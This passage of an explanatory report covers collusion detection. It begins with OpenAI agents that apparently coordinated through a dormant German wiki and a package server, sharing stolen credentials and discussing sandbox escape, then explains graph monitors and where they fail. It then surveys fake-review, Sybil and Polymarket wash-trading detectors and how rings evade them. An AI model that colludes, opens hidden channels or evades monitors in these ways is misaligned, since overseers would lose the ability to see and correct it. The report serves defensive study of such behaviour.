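The claim that OpenAI found the message board in June is also an inference. Network addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped, and 33 of them visited on 26 June. Von Arx and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably intervened. The timing fits, although the run could also have ended on schedule. OpenAI's statement gives no date for the discovery. It describes the incident as similar to examples of misalignment the company had already shared, and a spokesperson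 quoted in ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* said the incident had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls the silence a cover-up, partly because OpenAI's reply to a letter from Congress on 31 August did not mention the wiki.

The count of 18,000 posts is probably too low. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes activity before and after the original dates, including more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Volunteers have since linked at least 14 sites to likely agent activity, but *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that much of this has not been independently confirmed and that most of the new sites have not been traced to any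 company.

Von Arx and colleagues call the behaviour collusion because the agents cooperated to gain an advantage that their developers did not intend. The cooperation also worked against the task, which was to find the answers by searching. It is less clear whether the agents meant to hide what they were doing, since they posted in public and often under OpenAI's name. The incident is therefore a better test of whether a monitor covers the right channels than of whether it can detect disguised collusion.

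### Links through shared pages

OpenAI gives its models an official collaboration tool, but a graph built from that tool's logs would have shown these agents as unconnected nodes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that agents had occasionally improvised communication channels even when the tool was switched off. Typically, an agent left a note in shared infrastructure, as a memory aid or to test a system, and another agent found it and inferred that other agents were present. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

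To recover the missing edges, a monitor can include resources as nodes. A resource is anything that more than one agent can reach, such as a web page, a file or a folder. The monitor draws an edge whenever an agent touches a resource, then links any two agents that touched the same one. Popular resources would link nearly everyone, so it gives them less weight. If $d_r$ is the number of agents that touched resource $r$, one suitable weight for the link between agents $a$ and $b$ is

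$$w(a,b) = \sum_{r \,\text{touched by both}} \frac{1}{d_r - 1}$$

Under this rule each resource gives every visitor one unit of weight, split equally among the other visitors.

For example, a company runs 1,000 lookup agents, and all of them open a census bureau's home page. Fifty of them have a question about incomes and open the same income table. Three agents, K, L and M, also use an old wiki page, and K and L are among the fifty. The home page adds 1/999 = 0.001 to the link between any two agents, the income table adds 1/49 = 0.020 to the link between any two of the fifty, and the wiki page adds 1/2 = 0.5 to the link between any two of the three.

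| Pair | Resources in common | Weight of the link |
|---|---|---|
| K and L | Home page, income table, wiki page | 0.521 |
| K and M, or L and M | Home page, wiki page | 0.501 |
| Two other agents with the income question | Home page, income table | 0.021 |
| Two agents with only the home page in common | Home page | 0.001 |

Without the weights, the home page alone would link all 499,500 possible pairs of agents. Applying a threshold of 0.1 to the weighted links leaves only the three among K, L and M. K and M share no more resources than two honest agents with the income question, but their link is more than twenty times as strong.

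### Where the links mislead

The weighting makes the monitor less sensitive to a message board as the board becomes popular. If all 1,000 agents used the wiki page, it would add no more to a link than the census home page does. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 self-given names on DSEwiki. If the monitor treated the whole site as one resource, the site would add only 0.0003 to each link. Logging individual pages would help, and so would measuring popularity by a site's normal traffic instead of the agents' own visits. A jump from 20 edits in a decade to 17,000 in about six weeks stands out without a graph, but identifying the agents involved would still require one.

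Honest agents with the same assignment also read the same obscure pages. If the company split its 1,000 agents into 250 groups of four and each group's question had its own source page, every pair within a group would have a link of at least 0.33, and the monitor would flag all 250 groups. Copies of one model would add to the problem, because the wiki experiment by Tan and colleagues showed that they tend to look in the same places.

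A temporal graph can remove most of these false links by connecting two agents only if one wrote to a page and the other read it later. Agents can't normally write to a census table, so the table would link nobody. The message of 20 June and the reply 14 minutes later would become a directed edge from the agent that supplied the information to the one that used it. This method requires an accurate log of what agents write. OpenAI's environment was supposed to prevent agents from writing to the web, and a monitor that assumed it did would have found no writers. The method also helps less when the agents' work requires sharing, as when coding agents edit the same repository all day.

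Agents that change or share names cause a different error. DSEwiki had fewer than five edits per name, and its 3,700 names don't show how many agents there were, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. In the example, if K, L and M each used the wiki page under five names, the monitor would count 15 visitors. The page would then add 1/14 = 0.07 to each link instead of 0.5, and all the links would drop below the threshold. A site's log can't reliably correct this error. For example, the researchers' report, as quoted by Techdirt, describes agents making edits under an imitation of an administrator's name.

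Accounts issued by the operator can also make poor nodes. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for the package server, so a graph with one node per account would have merged those agents into a single node and hidden any collusion among them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. The run, meaning one agent's attempt at one task, is a safer choice of node, provided that the developer's infrastructure assigns the label and the agent can't change it.

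Agents may also have stopped running by the time anyone reads what they wrote. On the package server, one agent posted stolen credentials that agents in later evaluations could pick up. A monitor that links only agents active in the same hour would miss such an exchange, but extending the window to months would produce many more chance links.

The monitor can only include resources that somebody logs, and these are hard to list in advance. The agents on the package server changed the form of their notes between May and July, so a monitor built for the first form might have missed the second. Nolan reports that a statistics page at Vanderbilt University exposed some agents' database queries in a public log, which few designers would think to treat as a shared resource.

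### Who could have seen which part

No single party had the whole graph.

| Party | What it could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own agents' requests, runs and reasoning | Other companies' agents on the same page |
| Site owner | Every edit to its pages, with the time, name and network address | The agent's task, its run and its activity on other sites |
| Cloud or network provider | Which machines contact which sites, and how often | Usually the page and the text, because of encryption |
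| Outside researchers | Public posts on many sites, and any server logs that a site publishes | The agents' reasoning, and posts that left no public copy |

The developer was in the best position because only it could link a post to a run and a task, but its information was scattered. In the package-server incident, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, and responders found the board again on 27 June. Even after a server outage on 4 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought wherever a model has access to tools, and says its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and the developer's records can also have gaps. The evaluation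 organisation METR (2026) examined more than a thousand transcripts from the incident and found that its data missed a small fraction of the agents' communication.

DSEwiki's administrator noticed the posts months before the public did, but could only delete pages while the agents wrote new ones. Larger sites can search more systematically. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own records after the earlier disclosures and published a list of edits. It could say only that it believed OpenAI had run the agents. But a site owner, unlike any developer, would see agents from two companies meeting on the same page.

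Combining the wiki's logs with developers' logs would close much of the gap. If the wiki logs an edit to a page at 14:03:07 and a developer's log shows that run 812 contacted that page in the same second, investigators can attribute the edit to run 812, whatever name it carries. Repeating this for each edit would turn thousands of names into a list of runs. Privacy is one obstacle, because a site's logs also contain the addresses of ordinary visitors, which Von Arx and colleagues had to remove before they published their data. Developers also have no obligation to take part. On 17 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, and two of its first six reports describe agents sharing information through the package server and public websites. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still decide which incidents to disclose (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push,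 OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

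## Fake reviewers and fake accounts: limits on the size and density of a hidden ring

The agents on DSEwiki got their 3,700 names for free. Review sites and social networks have dealt with cheap accounts for much longer, because one seller of fake reviews or followers can run hundreds of them. Researchers have built detectors for these sites that apply a fixed rule to the interaction graph and come with a mathematical proof. Some look for groups whose members share too many links, and others look for accounts with too few links to honest users. Unlike a learned fraud detector, a fixed rule has no training data for an attacker to corrupt. The proofs hold even if the attacker knows the rule, as long as their assumptions about the graph are true.

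### Scoring a group by its density

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, studied sites where accounts review products or follow other users. In their graph every edge runs from an account to a product (or to a followed user), never between two accounts. A seller of fake reviews has to add many edges between its own accounts and its customers' products. FRAUDAR scores a group $S$ of accounts and products by adding up the weights $c_{ij}$ of the edges inside the group and dividing by the number of nodes:

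$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\, \text{inside}\, S} c_{ij}$$

This score increases with size as well as density. If every edge has a weight of 1, two accounts that review the same two products score 1, while 50 accounts that review the same 20 products score 14.3. Both groups have a density of 1.0.

A large graph contains far too many groups to check one by one, so FRAUDAR works by elimination:

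1. Start with every account and product in the graph.
2. Remove the node with the least edge weight to the nodes that remain.
3. Record the score of what is left.
4. Repeat until nothing is left, then return the group with the highest score along the way.

The returned group always scores at least half of $g^*$, the best score of any group in the graph. Every member of the best group has at least $g^*$ of edge weight inside it, because removing a weaker member would raise the score. Just before the procedure removes its first member of that group, the whole group is still present, so this member has a weight of at least $g^*$. It is also the weakest node left, so every other remaining node has at least as much. Adding up the weights of the remaining nodes counts each edge twice, so the score at that moment is at least $g^*/2$.

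A ring can't lower its score by reviewing honest products as camouflage, because those reviews add edges that lead out of the ring and the score counts only the edges inside it. By contrast, the simplified graph neural network that G fooled also counted links to outsiders.

A badly chosen edge weight would reopen this loophole. Suppose a review counted for less the more reviews its author had written. An account with 20 fake reviews could then add 180 ordinary ones and cut the weight of each fake from 1/20 to 1/200. Hooi and colleagues base the weight on the product's popularity instead. A review of a product with $d$ reviews counts for

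$$c = \frac{1}{\log(d + 5)}$$

Camouflage doesn't change how many reviews the ring's customers have, so the fake reviews keep their weight. The formula also keeps bestsellers from dominating the search, because a review counts for 0.25 if the product has 50 reviews but only 0.11 if it has 10,000.

### How much a hidden ring can do

Suppose that 50 accounts each review the same 20 products. The ring's score is its 1,000 fake reviews divided by its 70 nodes, or 14.3. If the densest honest region of the graph scores 6, the ring has to post fewer than 420 reviews to score below it. This cuts its reviews by 58% and leaves each product with about 21 fake reviews instead of 50. The ring also has to spread its reviews evenly. If 21 of the accounts wrote all 420, those accounts and the 20 products would score 10.2 by themselves.

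The limit of 420 reviews assumes an exact search for the highest-scoring group. FRAUDAR's faster procedure is only guaranteed to find a group with at least half the highest score, so if it returns an honest group that scores 6, the graph could still contain a ring that scores 12. This doubles the proven limit to 840 reviews. FRAUDAR may still catch rings with between 420 and 840 reviews, but this isn't guaranteed.

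Either way, the proof limits the harm a hidden ring can do but doesn't guarantee that the ring will be detected. A ring that posts at most 21 fake reviews per product can stay hidden indefinitely, and 21 good reviews may be all that a new restaurant needs. With popularity weights, the limit also depends on how many honest reviews the products have. Hooi and colleagues assume that at least a certain share of the reviews for a business that buys fakes are fake (half in their calculations), because a smaller boost would hardly be worth buying.

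On some real graphs the cap is strict. For a TripAdvisor dataset with about 90,000 reviews, the calculated cap for a ring of 50 accounts with 100 to 1,000 customers was under 2% of the possible reviews, or less than one fake review per customer on average. The cap was loosest on Amazon data. It depends most on the densest honest group, because a ring can hide behind that group.

The cap also rises with the number of accounts, since each new account adds a node to the divisor. If the honest maximum is 6 and the ring has 20 products, an exact search gives these limits:

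| Accounts in the ring | Fake reviews at a score of 6 | Fake reviews per product |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 420 | 21 |
| 500 | 3,120 | 156 |
| 5,000 | 30,120 | 1,506 |

A ring with few customers may face no cap at all. Its unweighted score stays below the number of products it promotes, however many accounts it uses, so a ring that promotes five products can never reach 6. One product with 1,000 fake reviews scores less than 1. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) reports a similar weakness in tests, where FRAUDAR withstood camouflage but did badly on groups with many more nodes on one side than the other. An operator can partly compensate by giving individual nodes a suspicion score, which FRAUDAR adds to the edge weights. For instance, the operator could give such scores to accounts created on the same day, though honest newcomers would then look more suspicious too.

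### Tests on Twitter, Amazon and conference reviewers

The largest test of FRAUDAR used a copy of Twitter's follower graph from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, in which 68% of the possible follows existed. Hooi and colleagues had 125 accounts from each side checked by people who did not know which accounts were controls. The checkers labelled 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended. The figure was 12% for randomly chosen users and 25% for users with similar numbers of followers. Among the followers, 41% had advertised one of two follower-buying services in their tweets, which almost nobody in the control groups had done.

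The block was clearly abnormal, but the checkers found no such signs in 43% of its followers. Some of these may have been better-disguised fakes and others real people, so an operator that suspended the whole block would risk many false alarms. The test also couldn't measure how much fraud FRAUDAR missed. The block held about 12 million follows, which gives it an unweighted score of roughly 1,400. A ring of 50 accounts with 20 customers can't score more than 14.3, even if every account follows every customer, so FRAUDAR would have picked this block and missed the ring. An operator can delete the block and search again, but the next-densest group may be honest.

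Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake accounts and 200 customers in a sample of Amazon reviews. FRAUDAR found nearly all of them with few mistakes once each fake account had written about eight fake reviews, with or without camouflage. The sample had only about one review per honest account, which made the ring easier to detect. *BadLink* (2018), which introduces a competing detector, reports weaker results. Every method it compared had trouble when fake accounts wrote only five reviews each. At 15 reviews each, with random camouflage, 18% of FRAUDAR's flags were wrong. This is compatible with the proof that camouflage can't lower the ring's own score. Camouflage can still raise the score of a larger group that mixes fake and honest nodes, and FRAUDAR may then return that group.

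Small rings are harder to detect. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied computer science conferences, where reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Many reviewers also submit papers, so members of a ring can bid for each other's work. The researchers planted such rings in two datasets, one of real bids from a 2021 conference and one of synthetic bids modelled on a larger conference, then ran several density-based detectors, including FRAUDAR.

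When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no detector's output overlapped with the true ring by more than 31% on average. Overlap is the number of reviewers in both groups divided by the number in either, so a detector that scored 31% and caught all ten colluders would also have accused about 22 honest reviewers. Rings that escaped detection got a member assigned to up to 30% of their papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

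An exact search for the densest group did especially badly. Ten reviewers who all bid on each other's papers have 90 links, or 9 per member. Any group of honest reviewers with more than 9 links per member scores higher, and the search consistently returned a group that was much too large. A better way of scoring groups might fix part of the problem, because the detectors missed fully connected rings of 8 to 12 reviewers even though no honest group of that size in the real data was fully connected. But at somewhat lower densities, honest groups of the same size do exist, and no detector that uses only size and density could tell them from a ring.

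### Tight groups that arise by chance

Even if agents chose their contacts at random, some small groups would be fully connected. Suppose that each pair among $n$ agents is in contact with probability $p$. The expected number of fully connected groups of size $k$ is the number of possible groups times the chance that every pair in one of them is in contact:

$$\binom{n}{k}\, p^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

This number drops below one when $k$ passes a size of roughly

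$$k \approx \frac{2 \log n}{\log(1/p)}$$

For a million agents with a density of 0.001, or about 1,000 contacts each, the formula gives 4. Chance would produce, on average, about 167 million fully connected trios and 42,000 groups of four, but only 0.008 groups of five. A monitor therefore couldn't pick out a trio like F, G and H by its links, but a fully connected group of five would deserve a closer look.

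At a density of 0.5, the formula gives about 40. This is an approximation that keeps only the leading term, and a more exact calculation gives about 33 for the largest fully connected group that would form by chance. A platform is unlikely to have a million agents that each contact half of the others, but a single project might be that dense. If half of all pairs among 100 agents communicate, about 28 fully connected groups of nine would form by chance.

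Project teams probably make honest tight groups larger and more common than the formula predicts, because it assumes random contacts. An operator would get a better estimate by counting the groups on its own platform, as Jecmen and colleagues did for honest reviewers. It can also check those groups for a second sign of collusion, such as a payment cycle.

### Random walks from trusted accounts

Another way to find fake accounts is to look at how they connect to everyone else, rather than how tightly they link to each other. Computer scientists call fake identities Sybils when one person or program runs many of them. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) starts from a network in which every link stands for trust between two people. An attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to each other, but can link one to an honest user only by winning that user's trust. Even a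 large group of Sybils should therefore have only a few links to the honest network.

A random walk makes use of this bottleneck. It starts at an honest account and follows a random link at each step. If there are $n$ honest accounts and $g$ links between the honest and fake regions, a walk of $l$ steps crosses into the fake region with a probability of at most

$$\frac{g\,l}{n}$$

With a million honest accounts, 100 such links and 14 steps, that is 0.14%. The walk must also be long enough to reach the honest accounts. The method assumes that the honest network is fast mixing, meaning that after about $\log n$ steps (14 for a million accounts), where the walk ends hardly depends on where it began. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough on data from two social networks and a database of computer science papers.

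In SybilGuard, an earlier system by Yu and colleagues, one account accepts another if long walks from the two meet. Each account forwards all walks that arrive over a given link along the same route, so walks that enter the honest region over the same link merge. Each link therefore yields only a limited number of distinct walks, however many Sybils the attacker creates, and each walk can register only one identity. In a simulated network of a million honest users, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 Sybils for every link to an honest user. SybilLimit reduced this to about 10, and they proved that the number grows only in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of honest users. Sybils would need nearly 100,000 links to honest users to outnumber them, compared with 500 under SybilGuard.

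Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, turned the idea into a ranking that a site's operator can compute. Their system, SybilRank, gives a stock of trust to a few accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours, so account $v$ receives

$$T_{\text{new}}(v) = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{T(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

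where $\deg(u)$ is the number of links that $u$ has. SybilRank stops after about $\log n$ rounds and ranks the accounts by trust per link. It has to stop early because the trust eventually spreads everywhere. In an example with five honest accounts and four Sybils, all the honest accounts ranked higher after four rounds, but after more than 50 rounds the difference had disappeared. If the attacker's links to honest users fall at random, the number of Sybils that outrank honest accounts is at most proportional to $g \log n$.

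Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. They checked random samples and estimated that almost all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake. Higher up the ranking, the share of fakes fell quickly to 50% and then 10%, because fake accounts that had befriended many real users ranked above the others. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so the share that SybilRank missed is unknown.

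### Fakes that befriend real users

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) checked these assumptions on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. The study covered about 660,000 Sybils that Renren had banned. About 80% had no link to any other Sybil (more than 70% according to the paper's introduction). The rest formed 7,094 clusters, and every cluster had more links to real users than among its own members. Most links between Sybils seemed accidental. The software that sent their friend requests targeted popular users, some of whom happened to be other Sybils, and Sybils accepted nearly every request.

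The largest cluster had 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 links among them and 9.8 million links to real users, or about 155 per Sybil. SybilLimit's bound is of little use in such a network, because even at ten accepted Sybils per link it would allow 98 million Sybils, many more than the attackers had created. Users were fairly careful, accepting on average 26% of friend requests from Sybils compared with 79% from normal users, but the Sybils compensated by sending many more requests.

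Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses other traces of this behaviour. It flags accounts that send many friend requests, have fewer than half accepted, and have friends who rarely know each other. On a sample of 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 normal users, it caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users. Renren then used it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. The third signal comes from the graph, so a monitor can still learn something from the links of Sybils that avoid each other. But the test provides little evidence of how well the detector would work against adaptive adversaries, which could send fewer requests or target groups of friends.

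The different results at Tuenti and Renren probably reflect how people joined each network. Tuenti was open only by invitation, so each new fake had at least one link, to the account that invited it, and Cao and colleagues found dense connections among the fakes there. They also removed links from accounts with an extremely large number of friends before running SybilRank, which cut off some of the most successful fakes.

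Three later methods try to use people's caution directly, so they all need users who turn some strangers away. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. At Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which relies on people responding differently to fake and real users. In tests on new Facebook accounts that had sent only a few friend requests, its AUROC was above 0.9. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, propose that an operator test which users resist fake requests, choosing whom to test so as to learn as much as possible about the rest. This improved several existing detectors in their experiments.

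### Copied agents that accept contact by default

On platforms for AI agents, identities are already plentiful. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people, or roughly 90 agents per person. Because agents are easy to copy, an operator can also build the larger rings in the FRAUDAR example, which have room for more fake reviews per product. If 1,000 copies endorse a single agent, the group scores less than 1 no matter how many times each copy does so.

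Default acceptance similarly weakens random-walk methods. Many agents exist to answer requests and may have no reason to refuse a stranger. If 1,000 Sybils each contact 100 honest agents, and the monitor counts every answered message as a link, the Sybils have 100,000 links to honest agents. At ten accepted Sybils per link, the bound would allow a million of them. If agents refuse no one, a detector that learns from refusals would have no data. An operator can restore part of the bottleneck by counting only links that use up an attacker's resources, such as payments to an independent seller.

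Agents also lack the stable identities that these methods assume. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that someone can replace an agent's code while its name and reputation stay the same. Yu and colleagues treat a compromised account as a Sybil, so an attacker who takes over a trusted agent with 1,000 contacts gains up to 1,000 links to honest agents at once.

Fake feedback may already be common in agent markets. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. It cites a study by Xiong and colleagues of agent registries on three blockchains, which flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as possible members of coordinated campaigns. The study flagged reviewers whose accounts had the same first funder, which is weak evidence of coordination among agents, as the x402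 payments showed. Its more telling finding is that one top rating, at a median fee of 0.3 to 5.5 cents depending on the blockchain, was enough to lift the typical rated agent above 90 out of 100.

Ratings based on payments can make this more expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a new provider for a particular buyer by tracing payments from the buyer to the providers it already uses, then to those providers' other customers, and then from those customers to the new provider. A ring can create any number of customers, but they affect the buyer's ratings only if they pay a provider the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that a provider with no honest customers can't score higher than the amount its ring has paid to such providers.

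They tested this on x402 payments by 813 buyers. Under their best rating rule, an attacker would need to spend \$8,259 to put a fake provider at the top of every buyer's list, or 20% of what the buyers had spent in 90 days. If the rating only counted shared customers, the same attack would cost \$358. The more secure rule was almost as good at predicting which new provider a buyer would choose next, ranking it first for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2% for the shared-customer count. But an attacker may want only the most valuable buyers. Reaching the top of the largest buyer's list would cost \$291, and that buyer had spent \$12,612.

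The proof also assumes that the ring controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. In the eight-agent market, A already buys from F. If F were in the ring with H, payments from H to F would count as evidence in A's ratings, even though the money never left the ring. A ring that has won one real customer can therefore deceive that customer for much less money than the proof implies.

AgentValve limits the losses a ring can cause. Each agent extends a limited amount of credit to others, and a payment goes through only along chains of agents with enough unused credit. If honest agents have extended a total of 20 units of credit to a ring, they can have at most 20 units at risk at any time. In a test, adding 10,000 Sybils did not raise this limit. The protection depends on honest agents being selective about credit. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, while the median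 payment in the x402 data that Ramji and colleagues collected was one cent.

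## Wash trading: accounts that trade with each other

A payment is harder to fake than a rating because money has to move, but someone who moves money between their own accounts still has it. Wash trading is trading among accounts that have one owner or work together. It makes a market look busy without changing what the group as a whole owns or risks. The United States prohibits it, but traders still do it to push a new token up an exchange's rankings or to qualify for rewards that depend on volume. The evidence is unusually detailed because blockchains publicly record many of these trades and the accounts on both sides.

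### How four accounts create volume without risk

In a prediction market, a Yes share pays \$1 if an event happens and a No share pays \$1 if it doesn't. Suppose both cost \$0.50, and one trader owns four accounts, W, X, Y and Z, with \$500 in each. W buys 1,000 Yes shares and X buys 1,000 No shares. W sells its shares to Y, and Y sells them to Z. Z and X then cancel their opposing bets and get \$500 each. The table shows each account's position after each trade, with No shares as negative numbers.

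| Trade | W | X | Y | Z | Whole group | Volume so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and X bet against each other | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| W sells to Y | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Y sells to Z | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Z and X cancel their bets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

Every account ends with the \$500 it started with. The group always holds as many Yes shares as No shares, so the event's outcome doesn't affect the group. If the trader repeated the sequence 50 times, \$2,000 of capital would produce 200,000 shares of volume.

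### Searching for cycles

If each trade is an arrow from the account whose position falls to the one whose position rises, the four trades form a cycle: X to W to Y to Z and back to X. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, searched for cycles like this on IDEX and EtherDelta, two early exchanges on the Ethereum blockchain. Their method has four steps:

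1. For each token, find the strongly connected groups, in which arrows lead from every account to every other.
2. Keep the groups that recur at least 100 times, since honest traders sometimes form a cycle by chance.
3. Add up what each account in the group bought and sold within an hour. If no account's position changed by more than 1% of the average trade, label all the trades as wash trades.
4. Otherwise, drop the last trade and check again. Then repeat the process with windows of a day and a week.

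Dropping one trade at a time keeps the search manageable, because even 30 trades have more than a billion possible subsets.

The method found \$159 million of wash trades, which Victor and Weintraud consider a lower bound. Most of the structures were very simple, with either one account trading with itself or two accounts trading back and forth. On EtherDelta, self-trades made up about 85% of the wash volume. These traders made little effort to hide, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform against an adaptive adversary.

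Using more accounts weakens each step of the search. If the owner keeps switching to new accounts, no group recurs 100 times. A longer cycle may not finish within the time window. Outsiders can also break a cycle by accident. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two accounts on the prediction market Polymarket that passed 7,291 No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. Then an outsider took one side of a trade, which left the two accounts with unbalanced positions. In another market, about 1,200 accounts passed shares along in uneven lots for five days while also trading with outsiders.

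Sirolly and colleagues ran the cycle search on Polymarket without its requirement of 100 repeats. It still found only 26.5% of the volume that their own method flagged, while their method found 80.5% of the volume that the cycle search flagged.

### Scoring accounts by whom they trade with

The method that Sirolly and colleagues developed doesn't require a cycle. It looks for accounts that regularly close their positions and trade mostly with other accounts that do the same:

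1. Give each account $i$ an initial score $x_i^{(0)}$, the share of its volume that falls in markets where it closed a position at least once. An account has closed a position when it has shed at least 99.5% of it.
2. Average this initial score with the scores of the accounts it trades with, where $b_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s volume that it traded with $j$:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(x_i^{(0)} + \sum_j b_{ij}\, x_j\Big)$$

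3. Repeat the second step until the scores settle, which took 12 rounds on Polymarket.
4. Flag a trade if both accounts score above a threshold, which the method sets separately for each market.

W, X, Y and Z all start with a score of 1 and trade only with each other, so their scores stay at 1. A professional trader may also close every position, and so also starts at 1, but trades mostly with people who don't close all of theirs. If the scores of the professional's trading partners average 0.4, the professional ends at (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7.

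The score doesn't depend on the size of the group. W could sell to a different account every time and still score 1, as long as the new accounts behaved like the old ones. Adding accounts therefore defeats the cycle search but not this method.

The method picks the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 at which flagged accounts trade least with unflagged ones. If more than 10% of the flagged accounts' volume involves unflagged accounts at every threshold in that range, the method flags nothing in that market. This rule protects honest traders, but it may also miss wash trading in some large markets. No threshold met the limit in Polymarket's three largest markets, all connected with the 2024 US presidential election. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that about a third of the volume on the presidential market was wash trading.

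### How much of Polymarket's volume was fake

Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to all 29.0 billion shares traded between November 2022 and October 2025, and it flagged 24.2% of them. The weekly flagged share began to climb in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60% that December. It fell below 5% by May 2025, then rose to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the method flagged 45% of shares traded in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time and didn't verify identities, and many users hoped it would give free tokens to active traders.

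The total depends on the threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.99 would flag 18.0% of the volume, and 0.9 would flag 29.2%.

Nobody has a list of the true wash trades, so Sirolly and colleagues checked the results against evidence that the score doesn't use. They traced direct transfers between accounts and found a network of 1,028 accounts that had traded 792 million shares, worth \$407 million, and lost only \$511 in total. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within this network. High-scoring accounts also closed their positions faster. Among accounts that had closed at least one position, 44% of those with high scores typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those with low scores. At thresholds of 0.8 or higher, the method flagged almost nothing before June 2024, although a method that mistook ordinary trading for wash trading should have flagged trades throughout the period.

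The transfers are the strongest of these checks. The history is weaker evidence, because honest automated trading may also have grown since 2024. The researchers found some of the other test groups by looking for accounts that traded mostly with each other. The score measures something close to this, so high detection rates on those groups are partly circular. None of the checks gives a false alarm rate.

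Estimates of wash trading in later studies of Polymarket depend heavily on the method used. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the same scoring method to its own selection of markets and flagged 13.8% of traded shares. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only self-trades and pairs of accounts that quickly swapped roles, and found a median of 0.97% across 600 markets. This figure is explicitly a lower bound because the rule can't detect patterns involving more than two accounts. A median can also miss wash trading concentrated in a small share of markets, and Sirolly and colleagues found it in fewer than 10% of markets.

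*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) used a simpler signal and flagged accounts whose volume was concentrated on a few counterparties. It flagged 17.7% of accounts, but these made up only 3.9% of the money spent. Many of them may be honest beginners, because anyone who has traded only once has one counterparty.

### Which traces the purpose forces

Sirolly and colleagues expect wash traders to adapt if an exchange uses their method, for example by keeping part of each position open or holding it until the event is decided. One group had already done something similar. Its main account, monasa, traded 6.7 million shares in one market but always kept at least 3,000, and the method flagged none of the group's trades. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the fall in mid-2025 came from a crackdown by Polymarket or from traders learning to avoid the patterns that the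 method detects.

Some traces are harder to avoid because they follow from the purpose of the scheme. A group that wants volume without risk has to keep its combined position near zero, though individual accounts can leave their positions open. In one group of 514 accounts, the average account gained or lost \$17,134, but the whole group gained only \$1,347. Some of its accounts had taken opposite sides of a bet and waited for the result.

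However, a monitor must identify the group from other evidence, such as shared funding, before it checks whether the group's gains and losses cancel out. Every bet has a winner and a loser, so a search for combined positions of zero would also flag two strangers who bet against each other.

Someone who owns all the accounts also doesn't have to share gains between them, and can leave the winnings in one and the losses in another. Colluders with different owners have to compensate whoever lost, but they can do so outside the monitored record. Many transfers between Polymarket accounts passed through exchanges such as Binance, where the public trail ends. Like the agents that communicated through a wiki, such a group would leave only part of its activity in the record. Secret settlement requires trust, since a member who is owed money can't sue for it.

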